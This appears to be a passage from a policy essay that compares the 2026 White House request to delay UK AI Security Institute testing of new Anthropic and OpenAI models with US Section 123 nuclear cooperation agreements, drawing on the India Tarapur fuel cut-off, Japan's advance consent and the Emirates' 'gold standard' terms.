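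Three weeks later, the explanation began to look more like government policy. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, President Trump met Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister over the summer, at the United Nations in New York. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office.

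An unnamed senior official explained to Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) also reports. The official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra earlier in the month, unless American officials had already finished with Astra by then.

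On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed itself. According to Butcher's (2026) summary of the story, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, AISI could again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan, by then minister for AI, lobbied behind the scenes. Butcher also writes that the White House request had prompted Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but Anthropic has not given a reason, and Politico reported the request more than three weeks after the launch.

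Most of what is known about the episode comes from unnamed sources. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) lists who confirmed what in September, and The Straits Times published Reuters' account of its attempts to confirm the reversal.

| Claim | Who supports it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release | The Financial Times; AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access | Anthropic's reason |
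| The White House asked both companies to wait | Politico's sources; an unnamed US official, who defended the policy; a British official, who confirmed the report to Bloomberg | A public statement from the White House |
| The companies complied | Politico, which found that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far | Any answer from the companies: Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI to Bloomberg |
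| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph | Confirmation from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, none of whom immediately answered Reuters |

### Access that rests on goodwill

There is a reasonable case for testing models in the United States first, because officials would want to fix any flaws a new model finds in American power grids and banks before more people can use it. The case is strongest for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had limited to a small group. It is much weaker for the three models of 22 September, which had already launched when Politico's story appeared. They were no longer secret by then, and giving a British tester early access is far less risky than a worldwide release.

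Even a request that only puts Britain second can deprive it of the whole benefit of early access. Under the June executive order, American officials may have a model for up to 30 days, and companies are in a hurry to launch. If a developer releases a model as soon as the American tests end, AISI has no time to examine it and get flaws fixed before release. The order of testing might not matter if both bodies worked at the same time, or if the developer promised the second one a minimum period, but nobody had promised Britain either arrangement. The order should matter less for open-weight models, since AISI can download them after release and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that the American review will cover only closed models.

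Goodwill had served Britain well until then. AISI had tested leading models for nearly three years without a treaty, and developers cooperated partly because skilled outsiders were finding flaws for them. A formal right of access might have taken years to negotiate and given AISI shallower access than Anthropic gave voluntarily when it shared prototypes of its safeguards. But the arrangement also needed the White House's consent, and Britain had secured only the companies'. The White House did not have to give notice under the 2025 deal, because it was not withdrawing anything it had promised there.

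A partner country is still exposed to the technology after its evaluation access stops. British firms and hospitals can buy a new model on the day it launches, whether or not British testers have seen it. In June the cut-off at least removed the model along with the access. In September the companies could sell Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in Britain while the government's testers had to wait for access.

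A minister's lobbying won Britain its place back 17 days after the request became public. Neither The Straits Times nor Butcher mentions a written undertaking from Washington, so the Office of the National Cyber Director could make the same request before the next release.

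## How a Section 123 nuclear agreement works

Washington had never promised Britain's testers the access they lost in September 2026. By contrast, Congress has always required a binding agreement between the two governments before an American company can sell a reactor or reactor fuel abroad. Section 123 of U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2024) sets out what the agreement must contain. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a primer for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), lists 25 partners with such an agreement in force, counting Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, as one.

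Nuclear trade needs special rules because the same materials can fuel power plants and bombs. Most reactors run on enriched uranium, which has a higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium. Further enrichment makes it usable in a weapon. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which a chemical process called reprocessing can extract from the used fuel. Enrichment and reprocessing are the two routes to a bomb, and much of Section 123 concerns who may do either. Congress wrote most of Section 123's present terms in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978.

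### The nine conditions

Congress listed nine conditions in Section 123. The table puts them in plain words.

| Condition | What the partner accepts |
|---|---|
| Permanent safeguards | Safeguards stay on everything supplied, and on nuclear material made with it, for as long as the partner has it |
| Full international inspection | International safeguards cover all the partner's peaceful nuclear activities, including those that owe nothing to American supplies |
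| No military use | Nothing supplied, and no material made with it, goes into a nuclear explosive, research on one, or any other military purpose |
| Right of return | The United States may demand its goods back, and the material made with them, if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its international safeguards |
| Consent to retransfer | The partner passes nothing on to another country or an unauthorised person without American consent |
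| Physical security | The partner guards the material adequately |
| Consent to enrichment and reprocessing | The partner does neither to American-linked material without prior approval |
| Consent to storage | The United States approves in advance any place where the partner stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium from the trade |
| Reach to copies | Facilities that the partner builds with sensitive American know-how, and the material they make, come under all the same conditions |

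Several of these conditions extend well beyond the goods the supplier shipped. If a partner loads Kazakh uranium into an American-built reactor, the plutonium that forms in the fuel comes under the American consent terms because an American reactor produced it. The terms also cover plutonium that forms when American fuel is used in a French-built reactor.

The condition on copies has the widest reach. "Sensitive nuclear technology" means non-public information that is important for building or running enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants. If a partner uses such information to build an enrichment plant with its own materials and engineers, the agreement still covers the plant. Of the nine conditions, this one comes closest to the problem of distillation in AI.

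Most agreements run for 30 years, but the safeguards guarantee lasts for as long as the partner holds the material or equipment, even if the agreement expires or either side suspends or terminates it. The United States, as supplier, makes no matching commitment, since none of the nine conditions obliges it to deliver anything.

Only a nuclear explosion or the end of international safeguards triggers the right of return, so the supplier could not invoke it against a partner that passed fuel to a third country without asking. The right would also be hard to enforce. Used fuel is intensely radioactive and a reactor cannot be shipped back, so in practice the supplier would need the cooperation of the government it was punishing.

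The conditions are lighter for Britain, France, China and Russia, the four partners that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The statute does not require them to accept international inspection of all their civil nuclear activities or to grant the United States a right of return. Nor does it require any partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, although the Emirates did so in a 2009 agreement that American officials called the "gold standard".

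### What the international inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), rather than the United States, does most of the checking. A partner without nuclear weapons must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. This gives the IAEA the right and the duty to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, to verify that none goes into weapons. The state declares its facilities and stocks, and inspectors compare the declarations with what they find.

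Kerr and Nikitin explain that under a comprehensive agreement alone, the agency can in practice inspect only what the government has declared, so it may miss a secret plant. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states join voluntarily, lets the agency demand more information and visit more places in search of undeclared activity. By September 2026, 160 countries had signed one and 146 had brought it into force. Among the 25 partners with Section 123 agreements, only Argentina and Brazil had not.

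Congress has not made the protocol a condition of an agreement. Under a 2019 law, if a country does not implement the protocol, the President must give four committees a report on how the agreement would serve American security, then wait 90 days before sending Congress the paperwork. The law exempts countries that already had an agreement in June 2019, including Argentina and Brazil.

A nuclear partner opens its plants to inspectors from an organisation it can belong to, which is easier for a government to accept than inspection by the supplier country. No international body does comparable work on access to AI models. During the Mythos and Fable episode, a company from the supplier country monitored the users and agreed to report only to its own government.

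### How an agreement gets through Washington

The Secretary of State negotiates the text with technical help from the Secretary of Energy, who must also agree to it. Both consult the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that licenses reactors. The State Department then writes an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement, in which it must compare the draft with each of the nine conditions and judge whether the safeguards and peaceful-use promises are good enough to keep American help out of weapons work. A classified annex summarises the relevant intelligence. Finally, the President must determine in writing that the agreement will promote the common defence and security without putting them at unreasonable risk.

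The process takes an average of 400 days from the first memorandum to entry into force, and a decade or more for some new partners, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). But a partner knows that several departments have had to examine the case and record their views. The Commerce Department's order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, by contrast, took effect the evening it arrived, without review by any other department.

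The President may leave any of the nine conditions out of a proposed agreement after determining that insisting on it would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defence and security. According to Kerr and Nikitin, no agreement now in force is exempt under this power. Congress excused India from some of the requirements through a separate law.

Congress reviews the text in two stages. The President first consults the foreign affairs committees of both houses for at least 30 days, then submits the agreement to the whole Congress for another 60. In practice, the President sends everything at the start and the two periods run consecutively, for a total of 90 days. A lighter procedure applies to research reactors that produce up to five megawatts of heat, as long as the agreement covers no nuclear material for larger reactors.

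These are days of "continuous session". Weekends count, but the clock stops whenever either house adjourns for more than three days. Under the U.S. Code's *Congressional review procedures*, the count carries over between the two annual sessions of a Congress but restarts from zero when that Congress ends. In 2016 too few days remained in that Congress for the renewal of Norway's agreement, so Congress passed a law to approve it directly.

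Members of Congress cannot simply ignore an agreement. On the day it arrives for the 60-day stage, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the majority leader of the Senate must each introduce a resolution on it or have other members do so. Both foreign affairs committees must hold hearings and report. If a committee has not dealt with the resolution after 45 days, the resolution moves towards a vote without the committee.

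The role of a congressional resolution depends on whether the President has exempted the agreement from any condition. An agreement with no exemption takes effect unless a resolution against it becomes law. That requires the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. A President who has just submitted an agreement is unlikely to sign its rejection, so a simple majority in both houses is normally not enough to stop it. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution in its favour, so opponents in either house can defeat it by preventing a vote or winning one.

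Before 1985 Congress could block an ordinary agreement by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the President. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a similar veto over an immigration decision in *INS v. Chadha*, which put all such vetoes in doubt. In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution that must become law, which made ordinary agreements harder to block. The same act required congressional approval for exempted agreements.

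The arrangement gives a partner a strong reason to accept all nine conditions. If the partner accepts them, the agreement can take effect without a vote in Congress. If it asks for a concession on one of them, majorities in both houses must approve the agreement within 60 days.

### One shipment of fuel

A Section 123 agreement allows the United States and a partner country to trade in nuclear goods and sets the terms for that trade, but it does not entitle a utility in the partner country to buy reactor fuel from an American company. Even with an agreement approved, trade can be blocked for years, as happened with the first agreement with China. Congress approved it in 1985 but barred export licences until the President had certified that China would use the goods only for peaceful purposes and had reported on China's non-proliferation policies. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress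 suspended nuclear cooperation. President Clinton supplied the certifications in January 1998, and the agreement became usable that March, more than 12 years after Congress approved it.

The American seller applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to export the fuel. Because this is the first shipment to that reactor, the NRC must ask the executive branch whether the export would be "inimical to the common defense and security". Under Section 126, the State Department collects the views of the Energy, Defense and Commerce Departments and answers within 60 days, unless the Secretary of State allows more time. Each department must have its own deadline and name an official responsible for meeting it, and the applicant should learn at the start what information all of them will need.

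The NRC then checks the shipment against criteria that largely repeat the agreement's terms. The partner must keep the material under IAEA safeguards and adequate guard, must not use it in an explosive device, and must not retransfer or reprocess it without approval. The U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures* also requires full inspection of the partner's other peaceful nuclear activities, which must be in place "at the time of the export". Congress has the NRC repeat the test because a partner might meet every condition when it signs and fail one ten years later. The NRC would then have to refuse the licence. The President could still authorise the export by executive order, but only after laying it before Congress for 60 days.

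Under the U.S. Code's *Regulations establishing Commission procedures covering grant, suspension, revocation, or amendment*, the NRC must give public notice of its proceedings and decisions and record the commissioners' votes. If the commissioners disagree, it must publish an opinion together with the dissents. It can also open the proceedings to the public if it finds that this would serve the public interest. The Commerce Department has no such duties when it sends a company an "is informed" letter.

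Once the NRC has licensed the export and the fuel arrives, IAEA inspectors add it to the nuclear material accounts, and it spends several years in the reactor. The spent fuel contains plutonium, and the export licence does not cover reprocessing. If the utility wants to send the fuel to a reprocessing plant, the partner government has to get further approval from the United States. That approval takes the form of a "subsequent arrangement", the legal term for a later decision under an existing agreement.

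The Secretary of Energy decides whether to enter into a subsequent arrangement, with the consent of the Secretary of State and after consulting the NRC and the Secretary of Defense. Under the U.S. Code's *Subsequent arrangements*, if any of these four thinks the arrangement might contribute significantly to the spread of nuclear weapons, the State Department must write a new proliferation assessment, normally within 60 days. The Energy Department must publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, with a finding that the arrangement will not harm American security, and then wait at least 15 days. For reprocessing, the Secretary of Energy must also send the two foreign affairs committees of Congress a report explaining the reasons, and wait 15 days of continuous session.

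The strictest test applies to reprocessing plants that, before 10 March 1978, had neither handled power-reactor fuel nor received American approval to do so. The Secretaries of Energy and State must both judge that using such a plant will not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They must give most weight to whether the United States would receive "timely warning" of any diversion, well before the country could turn the diverted material into a bomb. For other plants, the Secretary of Energy only has to try to secure comparable conditions.

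The United States can refuse at this stage. Congress has promised such requests "timely consideration" and said it does not intend to forbid reprocessing permanently or unconditionally, but neither statement entitles the utility to approval. By the time it asks, the utility has an expensive reactor, spent fuel under permanent American conditions, and little bargaining power. A government negotiating its first agreement would do well to settle the later steps while it can still choose another supplier.

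### Consent in advance: the case of Japan

The first subsequent arrangement that the United States approved, in 1978, let Japan send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. Japan kept requesting such approvals for the next ten years. It had planned its energy supply decades ahead, and each part of the plan depended on a US decision.

The two governments changed the method in a revised agreement, signed in November 1987 and in force from July 1988. In an attached "implementing agreement", the United States gave 30 years' consent to transfers of spent fuel from Japan to Europe for reprocessing. In a separate arrangement, which took effect in October 1988, it gave 30 years' consent to returning the separated plutonium to Japan by sea. The approach was controversial in Congress, which nevertheless let both go ahead.

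Advance consent keeps the prior-consent condition but moves the decision to the beginning. The supplier examines a whole programme once and sets the terms, and the partner can then plan without asking again. But the supplier has to trust in advance a government that may be very different 20 years later, and it gives up a regular opportunity to raise other complaints. The British testers of American AI models had the opposite arrangement in 2026, since the White House could reconsider before every release.

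The 30-year term of Japan's agreement with the United States ended in July 2018. The agreement remains in force, but either government can now end it.

### How supply ends

A partner can lose its supply without breaking any promise, because the NRC cannot license an export that the executive branch judges would harm American security. Congress has also listed conduct that is supposed to end all nuclear exports to a country. The list, in the U.S. Code's *Conduct resulting in termination*, covers conduct since 10 March 1978.

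A state without nuclear weapons loses American supplies if the President finds that it has:

- exploded a nuclear device;
- ended its IAEA safeguards, or materially violated its safeguards agreement;
- done work of direct significance for making nuclear explosives, without making enough progress towards stopping.

Any country, including one with nuclear weapons, loses access to US nuclear exports if the President finds that it has materially violated its agreement with the United States or helped a state without nuclear weapons move towards acquiring them. It also loses access if it has agreed to give such a state control of reprocessing technology outside an international arrangement that the United States supports.

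The ban takes effect only if the President makes a finding, and Congress set no deadline for making one. A President who would rather keep supplying an ally can leave the matter undecided. The President can also make the finding and waive the ban, on the same grounds that would justify dropping a condition from an agreement. The waiver must spend 60 days of continuous session before Congress, which can block it only by passing a law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Conduct resulting in termination of nuclear exports*, the NRC then licenses exports to that country again if they meet the other legal requirements.

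Congress set stricter rules for countries that the Secretary of State has designated as sponsors of terrorism. For them, the ban also covers know-how and nuclear-related goods with civilian uses. To waive it, the President must certify that the waiver will not increase the country's chance of acquiring a nuclear weapon or a reactor, and must establish a further ground, such as a vital national security interest. Congress left some safety equipment out of the ban, so radiation detectors, seals, cameras, and the gear needed to store dangerous material safely can normally still go to these countries.

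A country can also lose access to US nuclear exports if one of its companies is under sanctions for certain weapons-related dealings with Iran. A 2010 Iran sanctions law bars the United States from licensing those exports, but the President can waive the ban or approve exports case by case to other firms in that country.

Some agreements expire, and others renew automatically. Argentina's expires on 16 October 2027 unless both governments agree to extend it. Indonesia's ends in 2031 and has no renewal clause, so the two countries would need a new agreement and another review by Congress. Euratom's initial 30-year term ended in April 2026, and the agreement now renews automatically for five years at a time.

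Unlike Anthropic's foreign customers in June, a nuclear partner knows what conduct is forbidden. But the list of forbidden conduct gives it only limited protection, because the United States can refuse the next licence without accusing it of any of that conduct.

### Know-how and the list of approved countries

Americans can give technical help to foreign nuclear programmes, such as advice on running a reactor, without a Section 123 agreement. The Atomic Energy Act treats this help separately from exports of reactors and fuel, and allows it if the Secretary of Energy finds that it will not harm American interests. The permissions are known as "810 authorisations", after Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and mostly concern unclassified reactor designs, training for plant operators, and methods of making fuel. Sharing secret nuclear data does require a Section 123 agreement.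 Exporters of goods with both nuclear and other uses do not need one and apply to the Commerce Department instead.

Under Part 810, the Energy Department keeps a list of "generally authorized destinations". A company may send controlled know-how to a listed country without advance approval, as long as it reports the transfer. For other countries, it usually needs specific permission. The State Department must agree, and the Secretary of Energy must consult the NRC and the Defense and Commerce Departments. If the know-how is going to China or Russia, the Secretary must also consult the Director of National Intelligence.

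The list follows the Section 123 agreements closely, although the law does not tie them together. The Philippines' agreement entered into force in July 2024 and Singapore's in December 2024, and the Secretary of Energy approved both countries for the list on 4 September 2025 (U.S. Department of Energy, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*, 2025). Thailand's agreement took effect in July 2025, and the Secretary approved Thailand in April 2026, bringing the total to 51 destinations (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). Each approval came nine to 14 months after the country's agreement took effect.

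Part 810 resembles the control of AI models more than any other part of the nuclear system does, because both deal with information and help more than with goods. If the allies' "trusted partners" idea at Evian had meant exempting named countries, it would have produced a list much like Part 810's. That list has a clear advantage over the White House's AI scheme because the Energy Department publishes it. But a country's place on it depends on a decision by the Secretary of Energy. Congress does not vote on additions, and in 2025 the department did not ask for public comment, on the ground that the Secretary's decision had already taken effect.

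Whether a country is listed makes a considerable difference to exporters. Small firms told the department that a first request for specific permission could take up to 40 hours of legal help.

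## India: a fuel cut-off and the assurances it later demanded

Section 123 agreements do not normally oblige the United States to deliver anything, but the one it signed with India in August 1963 guaranteed one power station's fuel for 30 years. American deliveries stopped about 13 years before the guarantee ran out. When the two governments negotiated a new agreement in 2007, India wanted terms that would make a second cut-off harder.

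### The promise to fuel Tarapur

The station at Tarapur, near Bombay, had two reactors built by General Electric. France had offered reactors without safeguards, but India chose the partly safeguarded American ones because they came with a favourable loan, according to the Wilson Center's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*. In testimony recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), James Ramey, a member of the commission that then ran American nuclear policy, told Congress that the Tarapur agreement was the first under a new policy of assuring foreign operators of a long-term fuel supply.

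The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971) reprints the agreement, under which the United States would sell India "all requirements" of enriched uranium for Tarapur. In return, India would run the station on no other fuel, apart from plutonium made there. India also had the agreement state that it accepted safeguards on the equipment because the station would run only on American fuel. That sentence later gave India an argument that its own duties ended if the fuel stopped.

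The United States could end the agreement if India broke the safeguards terms and failed to correct the breach within a reasonable time. It could also end the agreement if the two governments could not agree on transferring inspection to the IAEA, but then it had to give India enough notice to arrange another source of power. The governments agreed on the transfer in January 1971, which left only the first ground.

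### The 1974 test and the 1978 law

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it called peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor for which the United States had supplied heavy water, not from Tarapur. The 1963 agreement forbade military use only of what the United States supplied for Tarapur, so the test did not break it.

Congress reacted with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. India now had to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to international inspection if it wanted American fuel, although it had not agreed to this in 1963. It had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and it would not accept full inspection. Congress allowed existing customers a transition period of about two years.

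The first shipment considered under the new law was one India had ordered years before. The NRC split 2–2 on the licence in April 1978, and President Carter then authorised the export of 7,638 kilograms by executive order. In a message reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India*, he argued that refusal would undermine efforts to persuade India to accept full inspection.

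Two more applications, for 39,718 kilograms in all, caused a much bigger fight. The State Department held that they fell within the transition period because the applicant had filed them before the 10 September 1979 deadline. The NRC unanimously disagreed in May 1980, according to Brzezinski's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Carter overrode the commission again. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980), he gave Congress several reasons, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the wish to keep talking to India. The most interesting reason was that withholding the fuel would allow India to claim that Washington had broken the agreement and so released India from its duty not to reprocess the fuel it already had.

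Congress could still stop the shipment if both houses voted against it. The House voted against it in September 1980, by 298 to 98. Six days later the Senate allowed it by 48 votes to 46, after Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*.

India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that only one of the two shipments had arrived (Rajya Sabha, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 1982). After that, the 1978 law barred further supply.

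### France takes over

India argued that a law passed in 1978 could not change an agreement made in 1963. It had a good case in international law. The agreement made exports of parts subject to American licensing rules, but it promised the fuel outright and left the details to a separate contract. Under American law, however, a later statute prevails over an earlier agreement, and the executive branch said it could do nothing without Congress.

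Neither government wanted to be the one to end the agreement. In April 1981 an Indian newspaper reported that Washington had decided to end it, according to NZPA's *U.S. 'has cut Indian N-link'*, but Washington did not do so. Rao told parliament that some terms benefited India, and that India should try everything else before accepting the consequences of leaving unilaterally.

In July 1982, around the time of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's visit to Washington, the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead and that the rest of the 1963 agreement stay the same. India accepted, then found that France wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, which India had always refused when the United States wanted it. India and the United States amended the agreement in November 1982, and French fuel arrived in May 1983.

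*Making A Mess*, an Indian editorial in the Girilal Jain Archive, complained that the government had released the Americans from their obligation without settling India's right to reprocess the used fuel. The criticism was fair, since the unfulfilled American promise had been India's best bargaining point.

### What the cut-off cost and what it achieved

The reactors never permanently lost their fuel supply. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* lists France, then China, and from 2001 to 2004 Russia as suppliers. The shortage of spare parts did more damage. Business India (1993) reported that the American embargo on parts led India to lower each reactor's rating by almost a quarter, from 210 to 160 megawatts. In 1983 US Secretary of State George Shultz promised safety-related parts if India could not find them elsewhere, according to the Christian Science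 Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983).

The United States did not get what it wanted from India either. India never accepted inspection of all its nuclear plants, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The cut-off alone does not explain this, because Carter had sent fuel in 1978 and again in 1980, partly to persuade India to accept full inspection, and that had not worked.

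Washington avoided the outcome Carter feared most, which was India declaring itself free of the 1963 terms. France supplied Tarapur with fuel under those terms, so India had no clear occasion to do so. In 2005, 12 years after the agreement expired, the American and Indian leaders still described the Tarapur reactors as safeguarded.

### The 2008 agreement

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would restore civil nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and open the civilian plants to IAEA inspectors. That came to 14 of its 22 power reactors, including six already under safeguards. India kept the other eight and its weapons programme closed to inspectors.

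An agreement on those terms could not meet the Section 123 condition of full inspection. Congress therefore passed the Hyde Act in December 2006, which let the President exempt India from that condition and from penalties for the 1998 tests. The exemption did not cover future tests. The two governments settled the text of the agreement in July 2007, and it came into force in December 2008.

| | 1963 agreement | 2008 agreement |
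|---|---|---|
| Fuel | The United States sells all that Tarapur needs | The United States supports an Indian reserve and helps to find other suppliers |
| Other suppliers | Barred at Tarapur | Named in the text as a back-up |
| Grounds for ending it early | Breach of safeguards terms, or no deal on IAEA inspection | Any, but the party must give reasons |
| Notice | A reasonable time to correct a breach | One year, with consultations |
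| Return of goods | No compensation after a breach | Market value plus costs |
| Length | 30 years | 40 years, then renewals of ten |

The U.S. Department of State's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) contains several assurances against a fuel cut-off. In Article 5.6 the United States agrees to support an Indian fuel stockpile to guard against interruptions over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies still fail, the two governments "would jointly convene a group of friendly supplier countries", such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. In exchange, India accepts permanent safeguards on its civilian plants, but the same article allows for "corrective measures", which neither government defined, to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stops.

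Article 14 lets either side terminate the agreement on a year's written notice, but the two must first consult on the reasons. They also agree to consider whether the problem arose from "a changed security environment" or a response to another state's actions. India could use that clause to defend a nuclear test that followed one by Pakistan or China. An alleged breach must be serious enough to count as material under the general law of treaties.

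The supplier may demand its goods back, but before removing anything it must pay their "fair market value" and the costs of removal. The two governments also recorded that using this right "would have profound implications for their relations". No other American nuclear agreement has similar language, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Advances*. The compensation clause makes the right expensive to use, and used fuel is also difficult to move.

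A less well-known clause covers ordinary licences. If an authority cannot process an application within two months, it must give reasons on request. After a refusal, or a delay of more than four months, the other government can demand urgent consultations, which must take place within 30 days. The American controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days, so under such a clause they could have ended before the first meeting.

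The notice period gave India less time than it may seem to. Under Article 14.2, a party that has given notice can stop cooperating as soon as it decides that consultations have failed or cannot succeed. The Congressional Research Service reads this as allowing a cut-off within the notice year, whatever the consultations produce. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, noted that Indian officials seemed to believe they had secured a one-year cooling-off period, while official American answers suggested otherwise. *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released* (2007), on the website of the Indian strategic commentator Brahma Chellaney, complains that the United States could suspend all cooperation at once. This is slightly overstated, because the United States would have to hold consultations first, though they could be short.

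### Do the fuel assurances bind the United States?

In a message to Congress of 10 September 2008, printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents (2008), Bush called the promises in Article 5.6 "political commitments". He wrote that the agreement was only a framework for cooperation and so did not make them legally binding. Indian officials were surprised. Rediff's *India intrigued by Bush's statement on fuel supply* (2008) quotes official sources as saying that the United States had to ensure uninterrupted fuel even if it ended its own cooperation. *India reacts to Bush kick* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports that, two days after Bush's message, the foreign ministry replied that India would be guided "by the 123 Agreement alone".

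The Hyde Act sharpened the dispute by stating that any fuel reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements", which could mean far less than a lifetime's supply. It also made it American policy to try to prevent other suppliers from stepping in if the United States cuts off nuclear exports to a country, whereas under Article 5.6 the United States would help India find those suppliers. The State Department reconciled the two by saying that the assurances covered only disruptions that were not India's fault, so they would no longer apply if India tested a weapon and the United States ended the agreement. When Bush signed the Hyde Act, he declared its policy sections merely advisory, but that did not help India much because his administration interpreted the agreement in line with those sections.

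Congress then wrote the American reading into law. The act approving the agreement gives its provisions the meaning that Bush and his officials had conveyed to Congress before 20 September 2008. Varadarajan (2008) pointed out that this included what Bush had said in his letter. When he signed the act on 8 October, Bush (2008) said that it did not change the fuel commitments recorded in the agreement. The two governments disagreed about what those commitments were, so both could welcome his statement.

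The text supports both sides of the argument over whether the fuel assurances in Article 5.6 are binding. Article 14 says that its rules on ending cooperation are not meant to take away from "the rights of the Parties under Article 5.6", which would be odd wording if that article contained only political statements. But the list of provisions that survive termination includes India's safeguards and its corrective measures and leaves out the American fuel assurances. More importantly, even if Article 5.6 is binding, it commits the United States only to support, negotiate and convene. The 1963 text promised to deliver fuel. The parties also left disputes to negotiation, with no arbitrator or court. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so the two governments have not had to settle what the assurances require.

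The 2010 arrangement that lets India reprocess American-supplied fuel follows the same approach. According to *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (2010), also on Chellaney's website, the United States kept a legal right to suspend its consent on national security grounds and gave India only political assurances about using that right.

### China: conditions before the first delivery

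Congress also held up nuclear trade with China for political reasons, but it did so before the first delivery, by keeping the agreement unusable from 1985 to 1998. No Chinese power station depended on American fuel, so the United States broke no promise of supply and shut down no reactor. China bought reactors from France, Canada and Russia instead. In 1996 it promised not to assist nuclear plants outside international safeguards, a step Washington had been pressing for. American companies lost sales because of the delay, but the government could still offer nuclear trade in return for better conduct.

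### Does changing the terms midway cost a supplier its influence?

After the fuel cut-off, India wanted a fuel reserve, several suppliers and compensation clauses so that no single government could stop its reactors again. In a 2009 text, Russia agreed to keep supplying fuel even if its agreement with India ended, which the United States has never offered. India has since bought uranium from France and Kazakhstan as well. By mid-2012, American companies had not begun any nuclear trade with India, mainly because of an Indian law that made reactor suppliers liable for accidents.

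Other partners' responses to the 1978 law are also good evidence against the simple lesson. The law changed their terms too, and most of them stayed. In 1980 Carter renewed a waiver of one of its conditions for Euratom while talks continued, citing the need to show that the United States was a reliable partner. Canada agreed to an amended text that year, and Japan accepted a 1987 agreement that included advance consent to reprocessing. These partners got time or something in return. They also had no weapons programme to protect, so accepting the new conditions meant giving up much less than it would have for India.

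The United States also kept some influence over India. *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, written in the 1980s by the Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, argued that Washington still had controls over Indian plants and hardly used them. The group's separate brief, *Tarapur*, claimed that the United States could even suspend the French deliveries, because France was acting on its behalf. That would have been a drastic step against a country to which Washington had already broken its word, and the group's confidence about the outcome seems misplaced.

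The strongest counter-evidence came later, when other suppliers adopted the American rule. They resisted at first, and *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar, 2019) describes how France and West Germany pursued their own export interests after India's test. But in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that Washington had helped create, made full inspection a condition of supply, and in 1995 France applied the same rule and stopped supplying Tarapur. India then had few places to buy fuel. To return to the world market, it needed the United States to persuade the group to exempt it, and it agreed to put eight more reactors under permanent safeguards.

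So the cut-off did little to change India's behaviour while France was willing to supply the fuel instead, and had more effect once the other suppliers had joined in restricting supply. Even then, India got its exemption without giving up its weapons, 28 years after the last American fuel arrived.

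## The Emirates and Saudi Arabia: strict terms, then looser ones

India already had its own nuclear industry when it bargained with Washington in 2007. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had no power reactors when they negotiated their Section 123 agreements, so the United States could hope for strict terms from both. The Emirates accepted strict terms in 2009. Saudi Arabia held out for more than ten years and in July 2026 signed an agreement without those terms.

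### The gold standard

The consent rules in Section 123 cover only material with an American connection, so a partner can still enrich uranium from elsewhere in a plant built with its own technology, as long as IAEA inspectors can check it. But the Emirates promised never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. American officials called these terms the "gold standard".

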